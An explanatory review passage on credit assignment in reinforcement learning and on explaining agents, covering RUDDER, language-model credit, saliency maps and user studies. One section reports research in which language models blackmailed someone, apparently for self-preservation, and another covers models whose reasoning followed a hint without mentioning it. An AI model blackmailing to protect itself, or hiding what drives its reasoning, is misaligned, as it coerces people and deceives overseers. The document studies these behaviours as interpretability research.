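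Luck also changes the prediction. If a shortcut to the treasure opens by chance, the step at which it opens gets credit regardless of what the agent did. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the ideal credit is the difference between consecutive Q-values, which includes the effect of such luck. Comparing actions within the same state removes that effect.

Another difficulty is that later states can make earlier actions redundant. Once the door is open, the current picture is enough to predict the treasure, and a network that relies on it may never learn that the key mattered. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To avoid it, they give the network the changes between consecutive steps, so that it has to remember the key disappearing from the room.

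### Faster learning as a test of the credits

RUDDER replaces the original rewards with these credits and adds a correction at the end of each episode to keep its total return the same. The best policy therefore doesn't change. If the credits are right, the agent is rewarded as soon as it takes the key and doesn't have to learn the connection across ten steps. It should then learn faster, so we can test the credits by measuring how fast it learns, without judging whether they look plausible.

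One of the tests is a task called The Choice. The agent's first action determines the expected return, and random events then add to or subtract from the reward, which arrives only at the end. The table gives the average number of episodes that each method needed, over 100 trials:

| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
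| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

Monte Carlo learning averages the returns of complete episodes, while Q-learning passes information back from state to state. Both slowed down as the delay grew, but RUDDER hardly slowed. In this table, a delay 3.5 times as long makes Monte Carlo learning 4.6 times slower and Q-learning 5.8 times slower. This is much closer to proportional growth than to exponential growth, although Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe RUDDER's advantage as exponential in the delay.

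The results on 52 Atari games are more mixed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and got higher final scores than PPO alone in 29 games and lower ones in 23. They then selected four games with long delays, where the gains were large. In Bowling, the reward comes about 200 frames after the throw, and the average score rose from 56 to 192. In an example episode, RUDDER gave credit to the frames where the agent steered the ball and where the ball hit the pins.

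A more direct test checks the credits against events known to matter. Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2020), in *Align-RUDDER*, used a one-dimensional world where the agent has to collect a key and then open a chest. They counted an important step as detected if its credit was above the average for the episode. After training on two to ten episodes, RUDDER's LSTM detected 46% of these steps and their own method detected 96%. Their method replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, a technique from biology that here lines up several successful episodes to find the events they share. An LSTM usually needs far more than ten episodes, so this test doesn't show how accurate RUDDER's credits are after ordinary training.

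### Credit from a language model

RUDDER learns which events matter from the agent's own episodes, and the alignment method learns this from successful demonstrations. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) instead uses a language model's prior knowledge of the world. In its method, Explanatory World Models (EWM), Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads an episode and lists the earlier events that explain each outcome, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each event. The method drops the events with the lowest weights, scales the remaining weights to add up to one, and divides the reward in those proportions. It can then repeat the procedure for the events that received a share.

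The number of repetitions, called the depth, can decide which step gets the credit. Suppose the language model attributes the treasure to the open door, and the open door to the key. At a depth of 1, opening the door gets all 10 points. At a depth of 2, taking the key gets them all. The credits also don't compare the agent's choice with the alternative. If the agent takes the apple, that step gets +3, whereas RUDDER would give it −3.5.

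Corcoll and colleagues tested EWM in Crafter, a game in which an agent gathers materials and builds tools. They held back all rewards for technological achievements until the end of the episode and compared EWM with two baselines, PPO without redistribution and LaRe. LaRe uses a language model to choose what to measure in an episode, then trains a network to predict the return from those measurements.

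The gains grew with episode length. PPO scored close to a random policy throughout. EWM and LaRe earned similar rewards in episodes of up to 150 steps, but EWM earned about twice as much as LaRe in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Longer episodes delay the reward, but they also give an agent more time to collect achievements, so the widening gap may not come from the delay alone. The agents used a depth of 1, so the test doesn't cover the repeated explanations.

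In WordCraft, a game about combining items into new ones, EWM can be compared with an agent whose credits come from the game's true recipes. Each agent has 50 attempts to make a target item. Every method reached the maximum score when the target took two combinations. When it took three, PPO did little better than chance and LaRe barely learned, but EWM almost matched the agent that used the true recipes. This is good evidence that the language model's explanations were accurate enough for learning, although Corcoll and colleagues compared the agents' scores rather than the explanations.

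Much of EWM's benefit seems to depend on the language model recognising the items. In a simulated film recommender, EWM worked better with the films' real names than with anonymous labels. In a similar test with anonymised videos, it did worse than ordinary step-by-step rewards. An agent might gain little in an environment where the language model has no useful background knowledge.

In the paper's largest gain in a recommendation simulator, the average return rose from 3.8 to 13.2 after the researchers blocked videos that shared a tag with any earlier video in the session. They had extended this rule from a narrower one that EWM found. The gain doesn't test the credits, and the researchers caution against counting it as evidence for redistributing rewards.

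### What faster learning leaves open

An agent can learn well from credits that explain very little. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes IRCR, which divides the return equally among all steps. If every run in the room lasts 20 steps, taking the key gets 0.5 points and taking the apple gets 0.15. The agent can learn from this to take the key, even though every step of the walk gets as much credit as the choice. Patil and colleagues likewise note that finding the largest jumps speeds up learning considerably even when the predictions are poor.

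In the film recommender, the simulator gave a known reward for each recommendation, so the correct credits were available. Yet agents trained on EWM's credits scored higher than agents trained on the actual rewards. Corcoll and colleagues used one model of viewers' tastes for training and another for evaluation, and in an example session, EWM's credits resembled the evaluation model's output. The higher score shows that these credits were useful for the evaluation, but it doesn't show that they correctly explained the training reward.

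Even perfect credits only show what earned the return, and they may not describe what the agent expects. RUDDER is designed to leave the agent with no future reward to predict. An agent trained on ideal credits in the room would value the key at 3.5 points, all due immediately, because in training it received the full credit when it picked up the key. A step-by-step forecast of its rewards would put all 3.5 points at the current step and none at the door. The credits could correctly connect the key with the treasure even if the agent had learned only that picking up keys is rewarded.

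### Replacing actions with random ones

Another way to explain a trained agent is to disrupt it at one step and measure how the return changes. When the agent in the room always takes the key, RUDDER gives that step zero credit. But replacing the agent's action there with a random choice between the key and the apple lowers the average return from 10 to 6.5. A random step during the walk may only delay the agent's arrival, which does not change the return if there is no discounting.

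StateMask, a 2023 method that Cheng and colleagues describe in their survey, turns this idea into a training procedure. A second network learns at which steps it can replace the agent's action with a random one while affecting the final reward as little as possible. The remaining steps are the ones that matter. The method needs access to the environment because it has to run the disrupted episodes.

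EDGE (2021) works from recorded episodes. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model, that relates the states in an episode to the final reward, and uses it to find the steps that generally matter to the policy. AIRS (2023) does something similar with a neural network but scores the steps of a single episode. These methods can run without a simulator, but Cheng and colleagues point out that they can't reliably evaluate states missing from the recordings.

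Disrupting one step at a time can miss a decision that the agent gets to make twice. If the agent passes the key again on its way out, a random action at the first opportunity doesn't change the outcome, because the agent takes the key at the second. Each step looks unimportant on its own, but the agent would lose the treasure if both were disrupted. The scores also don't show why a step mattered. They show that the choice between the objects was critical, but a reader still needs a causal graph or a rollout to connect that choice with the door.

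Researchers usually check such methods by disrupting the steps marked as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance falls. A large fall shows that those steps matter, but not that the method has found every step that matters or that disrupting other steps would have done less harm.

### Saliency maps over time

Arjona-Medina and colleagues decided against using gradients for RUDDER, because a gradient measures the effect of slightly changing an action, not how much the action contributed. The same objection applies to an ordinary gradient saliency map computed over the whole sequence that a return-predicting network reads.

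Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested how well saliency maps work on sequences in general. They generated artificial series with 50 features over 50 time steps and knew which entries carried information about the correct class. They trained several kinds of network on these series and made maps with gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, occlusion and other methods. They reported results only for networks that classified more than 95% of the series correctly, so the maps' failures are unlikely to come from networks that hadn't learned the task.

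The maps were better at finding the right time steps than the right features within them. When a map highlighted a time step, it highlighted almost all of that step's features, including those that contained only noise. For a game, such a map might correctly mark the moment of the choice but highlight the apple, the key and the wall alike. LSTMs, the kind of network RUDDER uses, were the hardest to interpret. Masking the entries that a map ranked highest reduced an LSTM's accuracy hardly any faster than masking entries at random.

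Ismail and colleagues also found that, in most cases, the methods that produced the steepest falls in accuracy were among the worst at identifying the informative entries. This is a reason for caution about the similar test for critical steps in an agent's episodes.

Their remedy scores time steps and features separately. It masks each time step as a whole and measures how much the saliency map changes, then masks single features only within the time steps that mattered. Multiplying the two scores gave much better maps for various methods. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, still found flaws in both the consistency and the robustness of gradient and perturbation maps of time series. Both studies tested classifiers, which don't choose actions that change the rest of the sequence.

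### Resampling a step of written reasoning

Language models that reason before they answer also produce trajectories. Each sentence of the reasoning affects the sentences that follow, and the answer comes at the end. Researchers can go back to any sentence and let the model continue differently, without rebuilding a game or a physical environment.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a model of 14 billion parameters and ten difficult maths problems. They chose one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, 144 sentences long on average. For every sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they used those in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two sets of final answers:

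importance = D(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original sentence)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. Calculations mattered most by that measure, but with resampling, the most important sentences were those in which the model made a plan or reconsidered what it had done. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation may be necessary for the answer but already determined by an earlier plan. In the same way, the agent must open the door to reach the treasure, but taking the key already determines that it will. Forcing an immediate answer misses the plan's importance because the model doesn't get to carry out the plan.

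They also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how its predictions for later sentences changed. The average correlation between these scores and the resampling scores was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Blocking attention mostly measures direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between, so the two needn't agree closely.

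Resampling has the same weakness as disrupting a single action, because the model may write the missing idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly and measured a sentence's importance only in continuations where nothing similar returned. They applied this to test scenarios in which models had blackmailed someone, apparently to protect themselves. The original measure gave all kinds of sentences similar importance. With the new measure, plans scored noticeably higher, while statements about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the decision.

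Plans may score as important partly because of how this measure is defined. Continuations that never mention a plan to blackmail will contain less blackmail, even if the original sentence did not cause the blackmail. This objection applies less to the finding about self-preservation, because blackmail occurred at nearly the same rate when statements about self-preservation were absent.

The replacement sentence also has to be one the model could have written at that point. Sentences written by hand to discourage blackmail or taken from other contexts had little effect. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Saliency maps made from edited pictures have the same problem, because the edits can produce pictures the agent would never see.

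Sometimes no single step stands out. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected responses whose reasoning followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the beginning of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small decisions, such as whether to go back and check a step.

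## Do people understand agents better with these explanations?

Researchers can check whether an explanation matches an agent without showing it to anyone, but an accurate explanation may still be useless to the person reading it. Few papers test whether explanations help their readers. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, published in October 2025, cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study.

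Those who do run such studies measure understanding in different ways. Some ask people to predict the agent's next action, while others ask them to describe how it decides or to name its goal. The same person can do well on one test and badly on another. Someone who has watched the agent take the key in ten rooms can predict it will take the key in the eleventh, but may believe it just collects keys. Only a question about the agent's goal or reasons would reveal that this person doesn't know the key is for opening the door.

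### Describing how an agent decides

In 2019, Anderson and colleagues compared saliency maps with reward bars, which show the future score the agent predicts for each action, split by kind of reward. None of their 124 participants at Oregon State University had taken an AI course or was majoring in computer science.

They watched an agent play a small strategy game. At each decision, the agent had to attack something in one of four quadrants of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage. After destroying something, it moved to a new map with its remaining health, so a choice on one map could affect its score on later ones.

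The participants followed 14 decisions. Each time, they predicted the agent's target and then saw what it attacked. One group saw no explanations, and the other three saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers marked the answers. An answer earned 25% for each of four basic ideas, with small bonuses and deductions for details.

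People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005, where anything below 0.05 counts as significant). People who saw only one explanation did not. The difference between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who didn't was significant (p = 0.0123), but the same comparison for saliency maps was not (p = 0.0858). Both comparisons include the people who saw the two explanations together, so they don't isolate the effect of either one. The researchers assigned explanations to whole sessions, but their tests treat people from the same session as independent.

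The descriptions differed in what people had noticed:

| What people noticed about the agent | Number of people | How many had seen the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It tries to maximise its score | 46 | 36 had seen reward bars |
| It looks ahead to later rewards | 13 | 9 had seen reward bars |
| It has an exaggerated fear of penalties | 8 | 8 had seen reward bars |
| It behaves differently when close to death | 15 | 10 had seen saliency maps |

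About half the participants saw each kind of explanation. If reward bars made no difference, there would still be about a 13% chance that at least 9 of the 13 people in the second row had seen them, so this is weak evidence that the bars helped people notice that the agent looks ahead. The evidence in the last row is no stronger, since a split at least that favourable to saliency maps would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The third row is stronger, because if the bars made no difference, the chance that all 8 people had seen them would be only 0.4%. But the researchers picked these four observations out of 18 for their interesting differences, so even this evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests.

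The eight people in the third row had found a fault in the agent's predictions. The trained agent seemed to attack its friends only when it had no other option. Yet its reward bars often showed large predicted losses from damaging friends, even for attacks on enemies, because the predictions still included losses from the random moves it had made during training. A person who saw only the game would have had little chance of noticing this fault, because the predicted losses never happened. Most of the roughly 60 people who saw the reward bars also missed it.

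The highest-marked description came from a participant who had seen both explanations, and it traced the agent's choices to a delayed effect. According to this participant, the agent attacked the largest base, which would do it the most damage, because it expected that surviving with little health would later force it to attack its friends to stay alive and incur a massive penalty. A saliency map of the current screen can't show this reasoning, because the friends were on maps the agent had not yet reached. The account is plausible, but the high mark doesn't prove it. To test it, someone would have to correct the exaggerated penalties and see whether the agent chose different targets.

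### Saliency maps added to video clips

People can also learn about delayed effects by watching clips of what happens after the agent acts. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether saliency maps add anything to such clips. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. One learned from the game's usual rewards, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty whenever a ghost ate it.

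The 133 participants watched a short video summary of each agent's play. Each summary showed five moments, with the ten steps before and after each one. About half the participants saw moments chosen at random. The others saw moments chosen by an algorithm, which picked varied moments where the agent's best action had a much higher Q-value than its second-best. About half of each group saw the clips with a green saliency map overlaid.

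The participants picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in their own words. They also chose which of two agents they would want to play for them, and received a bonus for picking the better player.

| Measure | Random moments | Random moments with maps | Selected moments | Selected moments with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for picking objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
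| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Without maps, showing people selected moments instead of random ones significantly improved both results. Adding saliency maps didn't significantly improve any result. The maps came closest to a significant improvement when people who had seen random moments chose between agents (p = 0.062) and when people who had seen selected moments described the strategies (p = 0.088). With random moments, people who saw the maps did noticeably worse at picking the important objects. The researchers tested only for an improvement, so the paper reports this result as no improvement.

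People who saw saliency maps were more likely to write that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man, while people who saw clips of selected moments were more likely to identify the agent's goal. This makes sense because a clip can show Pac-Man eating a power pill and then chasing the ghosts, whereas a map shows only which parts of the picture the agent is using.

Many people also seem to have ignored the maps. Fewer than one in three justifications mentioned the green areas, and some people said the highlighting hadn't helped. Huber and colleagues suggest that saliency maps are harder to interpret for an agent than for an image classifier, where a viewer only has to recognise the object that led to the label. Someone viewing an agent's map also has to work out how the highlighted area affects the agent's behaviour over many steps.

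People without training can misread saliency maps. In pilot studies, some participants thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over the screen, which they took to mean it was considering more, when it hadn't yet learned what was important. Among the 17 people with AI training whose comparisons of the agents counted, those with maps did better than those without, but each group had only four or five people, so this is weak evidence.

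*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people choose the clips themselves. The user specifies how a clip should begin and end and what should happen in between, and the system finds matching clips in a library of recorded play. For a simulated car, a user might ask for clips where it starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4, then narrow the request to those where it stays behind another car throughout. For the agent in the room, a user could ask for clips that begin with the agent taking the key and end without it reaching the door.

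In a test with people who knew something about AI, Amitai and colleagues found that this system helped them identify an agent's faults better than a fixed video summary did. The participants also formed their own hypotheses about the agent and used the clips to confirm or reject them. Atrey and colleagues had asked researchers who use saliency maps to test their hypotheses in this way. But the clips come from past play, so they can't show what the agent would do in a situation it has never met. Users also have to think of a delayed effect before they can search for it.

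### Naming the agent's goal

The 2025 study with 100 participants tested long-term understanding more directly. Its researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal:

- eat dots, with 1 point for each dot
- eat energy pills and ghosts, with 1 point for each
- survive, with 0.5 points for every step alive
- lose a life, with a penalty of 0.5 points for every step alive

Participants saw a position from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision and had to say which goal the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation and rated their confidence after each answer.

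The table counts an answer as confident if the person chose "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct goal | Share of answers that were confident | Correct among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar position during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| TRD: text and chart of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Text naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
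| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

The two explanations that look ahead did better than the two that concern only the next action. However, TRD's lead came mainly from one goal. The agent that was trying to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs in the forecast. They named this goal correctly 50.5% of the time, but averaged about 30% on the other three, which is close to guessing.

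The forecasts did contain clues to the other goals. An agent that earns 0.5 points for every step it survives should expect steady rewards, while an agent that hunts ghosts should expect rewards less often. Participants mostly didn't use this timing. They also rated TRD lowest of the four for confidence, ease of use and understanding. The researchers suggest that it may have been too technical, since a reader has to know what a reward is and how an agent learns from it.

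When people were shown saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for every one of the four goals. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, people most often said that it was eating dots. The researchers explain that people look at the bright objects and ask what a human player would want with them, but the network may use the same objects for a different purpose. SARFA was designed to show why an agent prefers one action to the others, so the result shows how badly people do when they use such a map to work out a long-term goal, not that the maps were inaccurate.

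Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People were confident in nearly half their answers about saliency maps, and about three quarters of those confident answers were wrong. With the next-action text, the most confident answers were correct only 20.8% of the time. Accuracy clearly tended to rise with confidence only for the videos. People rated the next-action text almost as highly as the videos for understanding, although the videos led to far more correct answers. Asking people only how well they felt they understood the agent would have missed most of this difference.

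The videos may have done best because they show the agent pursuing its goal. They don't describe how the network reached its decision, and a person could learn much the same thing by watching the agent play. The study had no group that watched the agent without an explanation, so it can't show whether the other three methods help people more than watching alone. It also compared a video with still pictures and text, so the format may explain some of the difference.

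The team that ran the study had also developed the video method and TRD, and one member had helped develop the next-action text. Only SARFA came from other researchers. The team's involvement is a good reason for others to repeat the comparison, although the team did report that participants disliked TRD and could use it for only one goal. It also acknowledged that several participants found the instructions confusing and that the survey didn't check whether people kept paying attention.

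### Predicting the next action

Most of the other studies test whether people can predict what the agent will do next. In the strategy game, Anderson and colleagues found that no group's predictions improved over the session. People who saw both explanations gave better descriptions than the control group, but they made the worst predictions on three of the 14 decisions, where the control group did best.

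One reason may be that people who saw all the explanations had too much to take in. At every decision, they took longer than the control group's time plus the extra time each explanation added when shown alone. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At one decision, a control participant correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. People who had seen all the explanations tried to weigh the agent's health, its friends and the strength of its enemies, and often predicted wrongly.

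When the agent did something counterintuitive, neither explanation helped people much in predicting it. In two decisions, the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group predicted its choice more often than the 25% expected from guessing. In one of these decisions, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. Reward bars may have helped with another decision, where the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend. About two thirds of the 19 people who predicted this had seen the bars.

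Madumal and colleagues tested causal explanations with 120 people in 2020. The participants watched clips of an agent playing a simplified version of StarCraft II and could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. One group received no explanations. Another was told which variable an action was likely to increase. The other two groups received causal chains, one in a short version and the other in a more detailed version.

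Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so a person who never guessed would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| Causal chain, detailed | 10.20 |
| Causal chain, short | 10.90 |

People shown the short causal chains got about 5.5 of 8 answers right, significantly more than the 4.2 for people given no explanation (p = 0.006). They also did significantly better than people shown the relevant variables (p = 0.034). People shown the detailed chains did not do significantly better than either comparison group. Half the clips required people to combine chains from different examples. People did only slightly worse on these clips, so they had learned more than a list of situations and actions. None of the explanations significantly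 increased people's trust in the agent.

The same group's distal explanations also name a later action that the current one makes possible. In the 30-person study that inspired these explanations, people often mentioned future actions. But a third of the participants had just read causal explanations, which weakens the study as evidence of how people naturally explain things.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports a larger study with 90 people. Each person took part in three StarCraft scenarios, each with a different type of explanation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

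| Scenario | No explanation | Causal chain | Causal chain with a later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an enemy | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Build something together with the agent | 46 | 50 | 81 |

Explanations that included a later action did better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but they were significantly better than ordinary causal chains only in the third. The ordinary chains did better than no explanation only in the first (p = 0.019), and that difference was not significant when the test compared people's scores instead of treating every answer as independent (p = 0.056). The advantage of causal explanations in the 2020 study may therefore depend on the task.

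In the third scenario, participants had to choose their own next action to help the agent, instead of predicting what it would do. To help someone, you need to know what they are preparing for, which could explain why the later action was so useful here, though the paper leaves the reason open. The gain from 50% to 81% is the clearest sign in any of these studies that people benefit when an explanation names something further ahead.

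Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested their 2022 method, which compares the influence of dangers and goals along two paths, on 81 people. Participants predicted whether an agent in a small grid would go up or down, without knowing which of the coloured shapes in the grid were dangerous. In the first round, the researchers decided which shape was dangerous only after the person had answered, so that everyone was wrong and had something to learn. Participants then made two more predictions.

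| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Influence of dangers and goals | 18 of 21 people (86%) |
| Average Q-value of each path | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heat map of the agent's value for each square | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The new explanations were significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the other two. The heat map shows the value of being in each square, so the study didn't test saliency maps. The groups also received different information. A new explanation could show people that the blue shapes were dangerous, while the Q-value explanation gave them two numbers, such as 9.84 and 9.66. Telling people which shape to avoid might have worked as well.

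### Comparing saliency maps with causal models

Together, these studies cover most of the alternatives to saliency maps, but they seldom compare them directly:

| Study | Saliency map | Forecast of future reward | Causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Huber and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* | yes | yes | no |
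| Madumal and colleagues | no | no | yes |
| *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* | no | no | yes |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | no | yes | no |
| Amitai and colleagues | no | no | no |

None of these studies gives some people a saliency map and others a causal chain for the same agent, and comparing results across studies doesn't solve this problem. A rise from 8.5 to 10.9 points in StarCraft can't be compared with an accuracy of 22.5% in Ms. Pac-Man, because the question, the game and the chance of guessing correctly all differ.

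A fair comparison would also have to separate knowledge of the game from knowledge of the agent. People learn from a causal chain that barracks allow the agent to train marines, which is true whatever the agent has learned, but a saliency map doesn't include such facts. Some of the benefit of causal explanations may therefore come from teaching people the rules. Neither StarCraft study found a significant correlation between experience with the game and correct predictions, but both used simplified or altered versions, so experience with the full game may not have helped much. Adding a control group that read a short guide to the rules would show how much of the benefit comes from knowing them.

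The tasks are also small. The StarCraft agents had four or five actions, and the grid study had only two possible answers. Most participants were members of the public who spent ten minutes to an hour on the task. A developer who works with one agent for months might learn to read saliency maps or reward forecasts much better.

### Correct predictions from a false explanation

These tests measure what people learn about the agent, so an explanation can pass them without describing how the agent works. For example, people who read that the agent takes the key to open the door will correctly predict that it takes the key, even if the agent was trained in a room without a door.

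Asking people to name an agent's goal is a better test because the researchers know which rewards each agent learned from. But people shown a caption that stated the goal would score close to 100%, even if the caption's author had never looked inside the network.

A faithful explanation can also fail to improve people's predictions. The reward bars in the strategy game showed the numbers that the agent used to choose its actions, including the exaggerated penalties. Spotting this fault would help a developer, but it might not help anyone predict the agent's next target, because the agent could choose the same target with or without the fault.

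A stricter study could use two agents that both take the key when the room has a door. Without the door, one would go to the apple and the other would still take the key. Participants would see explanations from rooms with a door, then predict what each agent does in a room without a door. Rollouts would give the correct answers. An explanation that only described the room would be the same for both agents, so it couldn't help participants tell them apart.
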